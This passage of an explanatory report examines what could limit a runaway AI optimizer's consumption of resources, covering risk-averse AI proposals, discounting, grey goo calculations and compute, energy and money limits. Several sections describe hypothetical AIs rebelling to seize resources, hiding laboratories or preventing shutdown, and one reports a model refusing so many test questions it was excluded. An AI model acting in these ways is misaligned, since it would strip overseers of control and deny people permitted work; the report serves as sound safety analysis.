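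q × 13.8 − (1 − q) × 4.6 > 0

and that requires q to be above 25%.

The logarithmic agent can still accept a long shot if the prize is big enough. For a prize of 10²⁴ units, it would accept a chance of about 8%. An agent whose value has a ceiling, such as 1 − e^(−R), would refuse any chance below about 63%, however large the prize.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have a ceiling of this kind, in case their goals turn out badly. Their example is

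u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Such an AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe by rebelling, and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

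Risk aversion can discourage an AI from rebelling, because rebellion is a gamble, but it gives the AI no reason to turn down a safe gain. Runaway consumption often requires no gamble. The software that outbid hospitals for electricity took little risk with each contract. Forethought acknowledges that its risk-averse AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer. It suggests training them to work as hard for an extra dollar when they have $1,000 as when they have $10, so that they stay useful as they grow richer. Rich people often work less for an extra dollar because they would rather avoid the effort, but an AI trained this way wouldn't have that reason to stop.

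Extreme risk aversion can also encourage small thefts. The AI in the example would rather have a 51% chance of earning $394 than a 99% chance of stealing $10. A much more risk-averse AI would steal the $10, because it would value $394 hardly any more than $10. Risk aversion therefore protects people much better against a single risky attempt to take everything than against a long series of small, safe acquisitions.

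### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom argued that a paperclip machine might never stop even if it were asked for exactly one million paperclips. The machine can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making them may be false. If it values nothing else, counting again is always better than stopping, and so is building more computers to examine the evidence.

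The argument depends on the objective not penalizing rechecking. Suppose each count removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so that the chance of an error is one in ten after the first count and one in a hundred after the second. If the objective subtracts a millionth of the value of success for each count, the machine counts six times and stops. If the penalty is a billion times smaller, the machine counts 15 times. A mistake in the size of the penalty matters little because each count removes only a tenth as much doubt as the one before.

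Real recounts aren't independent, though. A machine with a faulty camera may make the same mistake every time, and one that hallucinated the paperclips may also hallucinate the recount. Recounting soon becomes useless, and reducing the remaining doubt requires a second camera, then perhaps an outside laboratory or a new science of machine memory. These projects could consume a great deal, unless a penalty on resource use stopped the machine before it got that far.

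Checking can also work against the machine's own goal. Suppose the goal is to make exactly one million paperclips every year. Seizing farmland to build a counting laboratory could lead people to shut down the factory, which would ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, a shutdown is probably more likely than a remaining error, so the machine does better to leave the farmland alone. But the risk of a shutdown restrains the machine only while people can still stop it. That risk also gives the machine a reason to seek power, by hiding its laboratories or preventing the shutdown.

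A deadline works better, because if only the number of paperclips at midnight counts, nothing the machine does after midnight can improve its score. Telling the machine to deliver "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because it can deliver quickly and then keep checking for centuries that it did.

Another approach is to define the goal by effort instead of outcome. A machine told to run one paperclip press for eight hours gains nothing from adding a second press or from recounting or inspecting the paperclips. It may still assign some probability to the eight hours not being up, and if checking carries no penalty, it could keep buying better clocks.

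Limiting an agent's own effort doesn't limit the resources that its actions lead others to use. In a few minutes it could sign a ten-year steel contract, or rent a server and start a copy of itself without the limit. A designer could count everything the agent's contracts and copies use toward its limit. But that would turn a limit on effort into a limit on total resources, and someone would have to decide which consequences to count.

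### An AI that is easy to satisfy

Training may also produce unintended goals that people can satisfy with few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it the top score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

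To find out how much is enough, they would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive outcome it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, and it would then have little to gain from subverting them.

An AI that gets the top score regardless of how many resources it uses has no reason to use more to raise that score, but it might also do less work. Redwood Research therefore suggests a small bonus for good performance. If the bonus doesn't depend on how many resources the work uses, it again gives the AI a reason to use more.

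A larger difficulty is that an AI may have several goals. In the essay's simplified example, 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and harmful. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the remaining 10% can direct most of what the AI does, although the AI would still risk losing its easy rewards if it were caught pursuing the harmful part.

An AI's preferences are also hard to determine. The essay's author tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations to charity as rewards. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose an option in one trial and refused both in the other.

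### When building capacity comes first

An optimizer *discounts* if it gives results less weight the later they come. The *discount rate* is how quickly that weight falls. At 5% a year, 105 paperclips next year are worth the same as 100 today. Discounting might therefore seem to favour making paperclips now over spending decades building mines and power stations.

Whether discounting makes an optimizer stop expanding depends on how fast its capacity can grow compared with the discount rate. Suppose a factory can either make paperclips or use its machines to build more machines, which increases its capacity by 10% a year. After 20 years of building, it has 6.7 times as many machines. At a discount rate of 5%, the paperclips it makes from then on are worth 2.5 times as much, in today's terms, as those it would have made by starting immediately. At a discount rate of 20%, they are worth less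 than a fifth as much.

Building first therefore pays while capacity grows faster than the discount rate. In practice growth slows as sites and materials run short. In a standard model of this, growth starts at a rate g and falls steadily to zero as capacity approaches a maximum, M. An optimizer with discount rate r that makes a single switch from building to production should switch when capacity reaches

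K = M(1 − r/g)

If g is 10% and r is 5%, the optimizer builds infrastructure up to half the maximum. With the same g, it builds up to 90% of the maximum if r is 1%, and doesn't build at all if r is 10% or more. A more patient optimizer therefore covers more of the world with infrastructure before it starts making paperclips.

Discounting limits an optimizer's expansion less when growth is faster. If capacity could initially grow at 100% a year, even an optimizer with a discount rate of 20% would build up to 80% of the maximum.

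### The impatient owner

A high discount rate can do harm of a different kind. Suppose an optimizer owns 100 tonnes of fish in a lake, and the stock grows by 5% a year. It can catch 5 tonnes every year forever, or catch all 100 now. Dividing the annual catch by the discount rate gives the present value of fishing forever:

| Discount rate | Value of 5 tonnes a year forever | Value of catching everything now |
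|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 100 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 25 | 100 |

The patient owner keeps the fish, and the impatient owner empties the lake.

In 1973, in work on the economics of overexploitation, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a single owner with no competitors could find it profitable to destroy a stock of animals. Overfishing is often blamed on competition, since a fish that one boat leaves may be caught by the next, but Clark's result doesn't depend on it. It does require that the stock grow slowly compared with the discount rate and that catching the last animals still be profitable. Blue whales were an important example because they breed slowly.

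The relevant rate can come from the return on the owner's other investment options as well as from impatience. An optimizer that doesn't discount could sell its 100 tonnes of fish and put the proceeds into a stock of machines that grows by 10% a year. After 20 years the machines would be worth 673 tonnes of fish, whereas an untouched lake would hold 265 tonnes. An optimizer patient enough to build factories first would therefore also empty the lake to pay for them. In this example, no discount rate both protects the fish and stops the optimizer from building factories.

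Diminishing returns can slow the destruction. If a year's catch is worth only the square root of its tonnage, catching all 100 tonnes at once is worth 10. At a discount rate of 20%, catching 5 tonnes a year forever is worth about 11. But the best plan is to catch about 27% of the remaining fish each year, starting now, which is worth about 19. This plan still empties the lake, but slowly enough that people have several years to notice.

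Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the size of the initial stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied benefits that aren't proportional to the harvest. They found that when the discount rate exceeds the species' potential growth rate, extinction is the best plan for a small initial stock but need not be for a large one. Cropper later found, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, that if a species needs some minimum population to survive and its stock starts small enough, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate, however low.

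All of these owners value the fish at least as something to sell. If an optimizer's objective leaves out the fish, changing the discount rate won't add a reason to protect them.

### How long does an investment take to pay off?

An optimizer's *horizon* is the length of time over which results count for it. An optimizer with a short horizon has no reason to build a mine that will produce nothing until that horizon has passed. Whether an investment is worthwhile depends on how the horizon compares with the *payback time*, the time the investment takes to return the resources it used.

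Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and can double its capacity by stopping production for 10 days. The pause loses 1,000 paperclips, and the extra capacity takes another 10 days to make up for them. Doubling therefore produces more paperclips only if the horizon is longer than 20 days.

With a 15-day horizon, the machine should make 1,500 paperclips without expanding its capacity. With a 100-day horizon, it should double its capacity eight times and then produce for the last 20 days, which gives 512,000 paperclips instead of the 10,000 it would make if it never expanded.

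Better technology can make the same horizon much less restrictive. If doubling took one day instead of 10, a 20-day horizon would allow 18 doublings followed by two days of production, for a total of about 52 million. A developer who chose 20 days because it was too short for expansion would have to shorten it whenever machines became faster to build.

### Harm in one task, and in many

A short horizon limits investment, but it doesn't protect resources an agent can already reach. If the owner of the lake counts only this year's catch, it takes all the fish, because next year's have no value to it. The end of the horizon acts like an extremely high discount rate. An agent with ten minutes to water a sports field might empty the village's tank, and it would be more likely to do so because it doesn't care about tomorrow.

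A task's effects can also outlast the agent's horizon. If the quickest way to finish a job is to sign a permanent contract or leave a pump running, an agent whose horizon ends with the job has no reason to cancel the contract or turn off the pump.

Diminishing returns within each task do little to limit total consumption when the number of tasks keeps growing. Suppose an agent values the resources it uses on a task logarithmically, with a penalty of 0.01 per unit. It uses 100 units on one task and, if it starts afresh each time, 100,000 units on a thousand tasks. If the logarithm applied to its total use across all tasks instead, it would stop at 100 units overall.

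Forethought considers the same question for copies of an AI. If a million copies each care only about their own payment, giving each one 10 cents a day costs $100,000 a day. If every copy values payments to the others as much as its own, a single payment of 10 cents a day is enough for all of them.

Many copies might also abandon their caution together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies can take $40 or an even chance of $100. If they all gamble, they will receive about $50,000 in total, and the chance of getting less than the safe $40,000 is below one in a billion. Agents that cared about the total would agree to gamble under many forms of risk aversion, but not under the formula that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. Under that formula, each gamble is worth about $38 to an agent regardless of what else it has, so a thousand independent gambles are worth only about $38,000. The copies would therefore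 remain cautious and take the safe $40,000, a choice that most people would find absurd.

### Do trained models have these brakes?

Language models can show risk preferences that nobody deliberately gave them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. All 12 were risk-averse, to widely varying degrees. They estimate that the least cautious model would prefer a 14% return with a standard deviation of 35% to a 10% return with a standard deviation of 20%, while the most cautious would choose the 10% return.

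The models' preferences also depended on how the options were presented. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other.

Newer models look less cautious. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens (here, points in a game) and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. OpenAI's models had moved from caution towards indifference between the gamble and a certain 10 tokens. This is consistent with Buchanan and Foster's result, because they tested mostly older models and made them answer immediately. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that early models were more cautious when they had to answer without reasoning first.

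The newer models usually calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. The older models could do the calculation too, but they more often chose against it because of details of the situation. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues observe that such models take no account of diminishing returns. They treat twice as much of something as twice as good, and this linear valuation makes long shots attractive.

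Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were more cautious with larger sums of money. In one test, a gamble paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, with equal chances. The models valued the gamble at about $9.50 when the average was $10, and at roughly $8.5 million when it was $10 million. An agent with logarithmic value and no other money would have valued the larger gamble at $8.7 million. The AI in Forethought's example would have valued it at $5,000,069, barely more than the worst outcome. These two models show noticeable diminishing returns at high stakes, but far weaker ones than the proposal calls for.

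Claude Opus 5 was also more cautious in stories that put its own computing power, energy or influence at stake. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the team left it out of the main analysis. All the choices were hypothetical and had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict what agents do. They also measure which gamble a model prefers, not whether it stops when taking more is safe. Tests with diminishing rewards address that more directly.

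Evidence about discounting is harder to interpret. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire that asks people to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. It fits the answers to

V = A / (1 + kD)

where *A* is the reward, *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience. The models had values of *k* between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. By this formula, $100 a year from now is worth between $52 and $63 to the models and about $17 to the people.

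The models were therefore very patient by human standards, but not patient enough to run a factory or a fishery well. Someone who values $100 next year at $63 today needs a return of almost 60% to make waiting worthwhile. An optimizer with that discount rate wouldn't spend a year expanding its capacity by 10%, and it would empty the lake.

It isn't clear that models have a stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra reward for waiting, and most models' choices didn't fit the steady pattern that discounting predicts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among people. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, answers to a questionnaire might reveal little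 about how long an agent would keep a project running.

Developers may be able to train some of these preferences into a model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula with the ceiling, and trained four open models to behave as though they were always given the description. The models became more risk-averse, even though the training never used the main test's multiple-choice format. The results varied, and one model became too cautious, turning down gambles that the formula narrowly favours. Forethought reports that risk aversion learned with small sums carries over imperfectly to astronomically large ones.

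The training barely changed the models' stated interest in gaining wealth, which fits the distinction between refusing gambles and refusing resources. It increased their preference for short-term reward in all four cases. That preference could discourage a model from spending years building factories, but it could also make the model quicker to use up resources that grow back slowly.

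## What did the grey goo debate establish about how fast the world could be consumed?

A runaway optimizer is much harder to stop if it can grow faster than people can respond. The most detailed attempt to calculate how fast machines could consume the Earth comes from a debate about a different kind of machine, hypothetical robots smaller than bacteria that copy themselves using whatever living matter they touch. These robots are popularly called *grey goo*. The technical term for the result is *ecophagy*, the consumption of an ecosystem by self-replicating machines or organisms.

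### A bottle of chemicals

The grey goo idea became widely known through *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that would build things atom by atom. He imagined one made of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. With enough raw material they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle of chemicals they were floating in would run out long before then.

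In a later chapter, Drexler considered replicators that could live outside the bottle. He wrote that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He treated advanced AI as a separate threat that would depend on the systems' nature and goals.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a much larger audience in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology share the danger that they can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that grey goo could start with a simple laboratory accident.

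The same month, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how long the real biosphere would last, which neither Drexler nor Joy had done. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he began with the fastest growth he thought plausible and then looked for things that would slow it down.

### Two hours without obstacles

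Freitas assumed that the robots would be made mostly of diamond-like carbon. Rocks contain little carbon and almost no usable energy, but living things contain plenty of both. He estimated that all life on Earth weighs about 5×10¹⁵ kg and that 23% of this is carbon, enough for about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of replicators.

His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg. If every part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass after *t* seconds is

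M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a replicator needs to build its own mass. Freitas took τ to be 100 seconds, so the mass grows about 2.7-fold every 100 seconds. The time needed to use up the carbon is

100 × ln(1.2×10¹⁵ / 1.7×10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or just over two hours.

The starting mass makes little difference. A million replicators would finish only 23 minutes sooner than one. The building time matters far more, and a replicator that worked ten times more slowly would need 21 hours. Freitas considered a building time of one second, which would reduce the total to 76 seconds, but thought it probably unachievable because faster arms would produce more heat and make more mistakes.

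Almost all the consumption would happen in the last half hour. At the start of that half hour, the replicators would weigh about 18,000 tonnes, or one part in 66 million of their final mass.

### Distance, sulphur and energy

Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas estimated that robots this small could travel at about 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed. They would need about 30 days to cover the planet from a single starting point, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points, and 40 minutes from a million.

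Freitas concluded that distance alone doesn't rule out very fast ecophagy. But an accidental leak would spread much more slowly, because it would start at one laboratory. For ecophagy to start in a million places, someone would have to carry the replicators to them.

Some of the materials are also scarce. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur makes up as much as 8% of the weight, compared with 0.2% of the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, so a copy that would otherwise take two hours would take three and a half days. This limit applies to those early designs, and other designs might need less sulphur.

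Energy is a harder limit to design around. A square metre of land holds on average about 10 kg of living matter, from which replicators could recover roughly 100 megajoules (MJ), about ten times what a day of strong sunlight provides to the same area. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of replicators by ordinary methods would dissipate about 100 MJ. A kilogram of living matter would therefore provide only enough energy for 0.1 kg of replicators, though it has enough carbon for 0.23 kg.

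Freitas therefore doubted that replicators could convert the whole biosphere using chemical energy alone. This limit would do little to protect living things, because the replicators would still kill organisms whose carbon they didn't use, and that carbon could escape as carbon dioxide.

Replicators powered by sunlight could keep multiplying, but they would eventually shade each other. Freitas analyzed a case he called *grey dust*, in which airborne robots build copies from the gases around them. Their numbers would grow exponentially for two days, until they covered the sky one layer deep. After that, they could add new robots only at a steady rate, and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

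The plants below would already be in the dark by the time that limit took effect. Instruments in 2000 could detect a 1% dimming of the sun, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped better dust monitors would raise the alarm much earlier.

### Waste heat

Freitas's strictest limit is heat. Replicators warm their surroundings as they work, and the Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. In his approximation, a surface at a temperature of T kelvin radiates 2.8×10⁷ T⁴ watts, while sunlight supplies 1.75×10¹⁷ watts. The difference is the heat that replicators can release without pushing the temperature above T. If their final doubling releases E joules, it takes at least

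t = E / (2.8×10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75×10¹⁷)

seconds.

Without replicators, the formula gives a temperature of about 281 K, or 8°C. At 285 K, replicators could release about 10¹⁶ watts, around a thousand times the power people generated in 2000. Freitas counted 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram of living matter, a total of 5×10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, releasing that much heat takes 5×10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

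He chose this temperature because he thought climate scientists would notice 4°C of warming immediately. Replicators could work faster if they ran hotter or wasted less energy:

| Heat released per kilogram | Final doubling at 12°C | Final doubling at 27°C | Final doubling at 100°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
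| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Above 100°C, water would boil at normal pressure, and replicators would lose the liquid chemistry they might need to digest their food.

Heat would not slow the early stages. At 27°C and 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators that could spread quickly enough would reach 50 million tonnes in under two hours. The global heat limit would take effect only at that point, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months, half of it for the last doubling.

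These long estimates assume more heat than the biosphere could release. Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, only a fifth of the heat he assigns to the final doubling. Any additional energy would have to come from sunlight, most of which warms the Earth whether or not a replicator uses it first. If the final doubling released half the biosphere's energy, his formula would give about two months at 12°C instead of 20 months. Replicators that needed more energy than this could still take longer, but because they had to wait for sunlight, not because of overheating.

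### Would a warning be enough?

Freitas concluded that people could detect every kind of ecophagy he examined early enough to defend themselves. He recommended using infrared satellites to watch the Earth's surface for hot spots, researching defences, and banning experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves.

The software developer Hal Finney challenged this conclusion within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He called the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that the replicators go slowly to avoid attention. People would notice the loss of New York long before they noticed 4°C of warming. By Freitas's figures, replicators could consume as much living matter as an area the size of Wales contains before the global heat limit began to slow them.

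Finney also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was too pessimistic about the replicators' efficiency. Freitas himself estimated that plants dissipate only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the time falls from seven months to about three weeks.

Six days after Finney's message, Peter McCluskey (2000) pointed out in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* that replicators don't need to convert living things to kill them. He imagined a replicator that turns 10% of the nearby living matter into copies and keeps the other 90%, cut into pieces, in a "stomach". Most of the waste heat would come later, so the destruction could spread about ten times faster. Combined with Finney's more efficient chemistry, this would cut the time from seven months to about two days.

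Freitas had described an even more efficient attack, in which robots multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying tissue. He calculated that robots making up 0.06% of a person's weight, or about 42 grams, could kill that person in one second. The heat limit is therefore a good guide to how quickly replicators can turn the world into more replicators, but they could ruin the world faster than it suggests.

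Both critics objected that detecting a threat is easier than stopping it. McCluskey mentioned AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which can do enormous harm even when people see them coming. Freitas proposed a defence force of other robots. These would have some advantages, since people could stockpile them in advance and a machine is usually easier to break than to build. To protect all plants and animals, he suggested using about 10²¹ of them, which would inspect every cell on Earth about once a year.

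Finney replied that this compares defenders advanced enough to enter and check every cell on the planet with crude attackers that use energy less efficiently than a plant. Someone might build the attackers long before anyone could build the defenders. Joy later objected that a shield of such defenders looked too dangerous to deploy.

Freitas's case is stronger for slow ecophagy. Replicators that consumed the biosphere slowly enough to hide their heat would need many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime. He estimated that the replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace this regrowth. People would also have years to look for the replicators directly.

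### Factories without free-living robots

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody has a good reason to build grey goo. Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that manufacturing with molecular machines doesn't require robots that copy themselves. A desktop factory with tiny working parts would be simpler and more efficient, and, like a printer, it couldn't move around on its own. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" from what people might do with nanotechnology on purpose, and wished he had chosen a less catchy name.

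Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reached a similar view that year in a joint report on nanotechnology. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and gave more attention to the possible health effects of very small particles.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what a free-living replicator would have to do: move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own instructions, break down random chemicals and build new machines from them. A part from a desktop factory can do only the last of these, and stops when someone unplugs the factory. It is therefore very hard to see how the kind of accident Joy feared could start grey goo.

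But the Center compares grey goo to computer viruses, which hobbyists have written and released without any commercial incentive. Drexler agrees that no law of physics forbids runaway replicators, and Freitas wanted governments to ban the dangerous kinds and monitor for them. The 2004 argument is a reason to think grey goo much less likely, but it doesn't change how fast grey goo would grow if somebody built it.

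### Mirror bacteria

Ordinary bacteria already have everything on the Center's list. They can travel, and they have protective walls, genetic instructions and the chemistry to feed and reproduce. Since 2024, the main debate about dangerous new replicators has concerned a kind of bacterium that nobody has yet made.

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life uses mostly right-handed sugars and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. In *mirror bacteria*, all of these molecules would be reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) warned that such organisms could be extremely dangerous. Some of the 38 scientists behind the warning had spent years working towards the technology.

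Two of them explain in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might resist many of the immune system's defences. They expect that scientists could make such bacteria within 10 to 30 years. *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*, an announcement from the Sainsbury Laboratory, a plant research institute with two scientists in the group, says the bacteria are probably decades away. The group wrote that it was at first sceptical of the danger. It concludes that mirror organisms "should not be created", in a passage quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

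Mirror bacteria would probably grow far more slowly than Freitas's robots. The fastest bacteria he found take 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce, and only with suitable food and temperatures. Mirror bacteria couldn't easily digest most ordinary sugars, which have the wrong handedness for them, though some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images.

Slow growth wouldn't make these bacteria safe, because they could harm plants and animals by infecting them, without converting much of their tissue into more bacteria. They would be an example of McCluskey's point. Their waste heat would be far too small to limit their spread or for a satellite to detect.

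### Replicators and optimizers

A replicator copies itself because of how its parts work. It doesn't compare actions or rank outcomes, so it has no objective for its designers to misspecify. Some of the same arithmetic still applies to an optimizer.

Replicators and optimizers can both grow exponentially, replicators by copying themselves and optimizers by putting what they earn or build into more capacity. Half of the total consumption comes in the last doubling, so people may see little wrong until very late. Heat limits both, because machines that release 10¹⁶ watts at the Earth's surface will warm it whether they are consuming forests, making paperclips or running computers.

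But grey goo and an optimizer with a badly written objective could consume resources at completely different speeds. The paperclip software that doubled its consumption every month took seven months to go from 1% of a resource to all of it. Freitas's replicators double in about 69 seconds, so they would need about eight minutes. They are that fast because of an imagined technology for building with atoms, which the optimizer would have to invent or obtain from someone else. Until then, grey goo is a poor guide to how quickly the optimizer could consume anything.

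An optimizer's main advantage over a replicator is that it can look for ways around its limits. A replicator that runs short of sulphur has to wait, while an optimizer could open a sulphur mine or redesign its machines. To manage heat, it could spread its equipment across a million places, use chemistry that releases less heat, or put its hottest factories in orbit. Finney and McCluskey found several ways around Freitas's limits in a few days, but a replicator can use them only if its designer builds them in or it happens to evolve them. The limits are therefore more reliable for the accidental replicator that Joy feared than for a system that can search for better plans.

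Searching over plans can also lead an optimizer to consume less, if waiting would serve its goal better or if resource use is penalized. A replicator has no such mechanism to stop it while it still has food and energy.

The same ability makes an optimizer's waste heat a less dependable warning. An optimizer might switch to a cooler process because it saves electricity. People watching for hot spots would then be less likely to notice its growth, even if it had never tried to hide.

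## What limits the compute, energy and money an AI could consume?

Unlike grey goo, which would build itself out of whatever it touched, an AI on ordinary computers needs chips and electricity that other people produce, and money to pay for both. As it grew, it would probably run short of money first, then reach the limits its suppliers set, and then run short of chips and power. It would take a very long time to overheat the planet.

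### Spending authority

An agent can spend only what somebody lets it spend, and it must stop as soon as the account is empty, which can happen quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a team of three people whose 100 or so coding agents used $1,305,088.81 worth of OpenAI's models in 30 days. At that rate, $10,000 lasts five and a half hours. The team meant to spend the money, and OpenAI, which employs the project's creator, paid the bill. Some users have no such limit, since OpenAI doesn't cap its own employees' use, according to SmarterX.

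Earning money loosens this limit more than any other, if the AI controls the income. Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 a month, and each dollar it spends on computing earns $1.10 a month later. If it can spend everything it earns, its budget doubles about every seven months and reaches $1 million a month in four years. If each dollar earns $2, the budget reaches $1 million a month in seven months. If the income goes into an account that only the owner can use, the agent's budget stays at $10,000 a month.

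Income from AI can already support very fast growth in spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the company's annualized revenue as $65 billion, but people at Anthropic, rather than its AI systems, decide how to spend it.

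### Provider quotas

Companies that rent out models and servers usually limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, or how many chips it can rent at once. A per-minute quota takes effect within a minute, but it limits the rate of use, not the total. A customer with a quota of 1 million tokens a minute can still use 43 billion in 30 days. By comparison, the OpenClaw team averaged about 14 million tokens a minute.

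A customer with money can often get a higher quota or open an account with another provider. Restricting one source of compute may also move the demand elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, researchers' compute use for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. People made those choices, but an optimizer seeking compute would have the same reason to make them.

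### Chips

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick.

Demand is still ahead of supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expects a shortage of it to last at least until the end of 2027. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises governments.)

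A shortage of new chips limits the world's total computing, but one AI could still increase its share. Stewart reports an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or almost 2 billion using cheaper ones. Growing from 100 agents to 100 million takes about 20 doublings. An AI could do that without new chips, but only by taking over most of the chips other people were using.

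An AI that sought a large share of the world's chips would have to outbid some very rich companies. The combined capital expenditure of five of them exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by 75% in 2026 (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). An AI with modest earnings could rent a few thousand chips within days, but it couldn't get a large share of the supply.

An AI could do more with the chips it had, though. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, so the same money buys roughly 13 times as much after a year. An optimizer without a stopping point would use the savings to do more work.

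### Grid connections

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, while consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% and total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure.

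The wait for a grid connection limits how fast data centres can grow. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), lists grid connections, transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines among the bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years. In Britain, the IET, an engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

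A developer with enough money can try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a private power station. Kauf counts 47 GW of planned gas projects at American data centres. But the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of such power worldwide by 2030, and satellite images indicate that about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. A reliable private supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so the developer may have to wait for turbines instead.

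The grid limits how fast total computing can grow, but an AI that rents chips in an existing data centre doesn't have to wait for the grid to expand. The grid would limit a single AI only once that AI needed its own data centres.

### Rising prices

A large buyer can raise prices within hours or days, long before anyone finishes a new power station. For example, an AI might earn $3 for each hour it uses a chip and pay $1 in rent. If its demand is large enough to double the rent each time its use doubles, two doublings raise the rent to $4. The AI then loses $1 per hour on each chip and has to cut back when its savings run out. Until then, other renters pay the higher price too.

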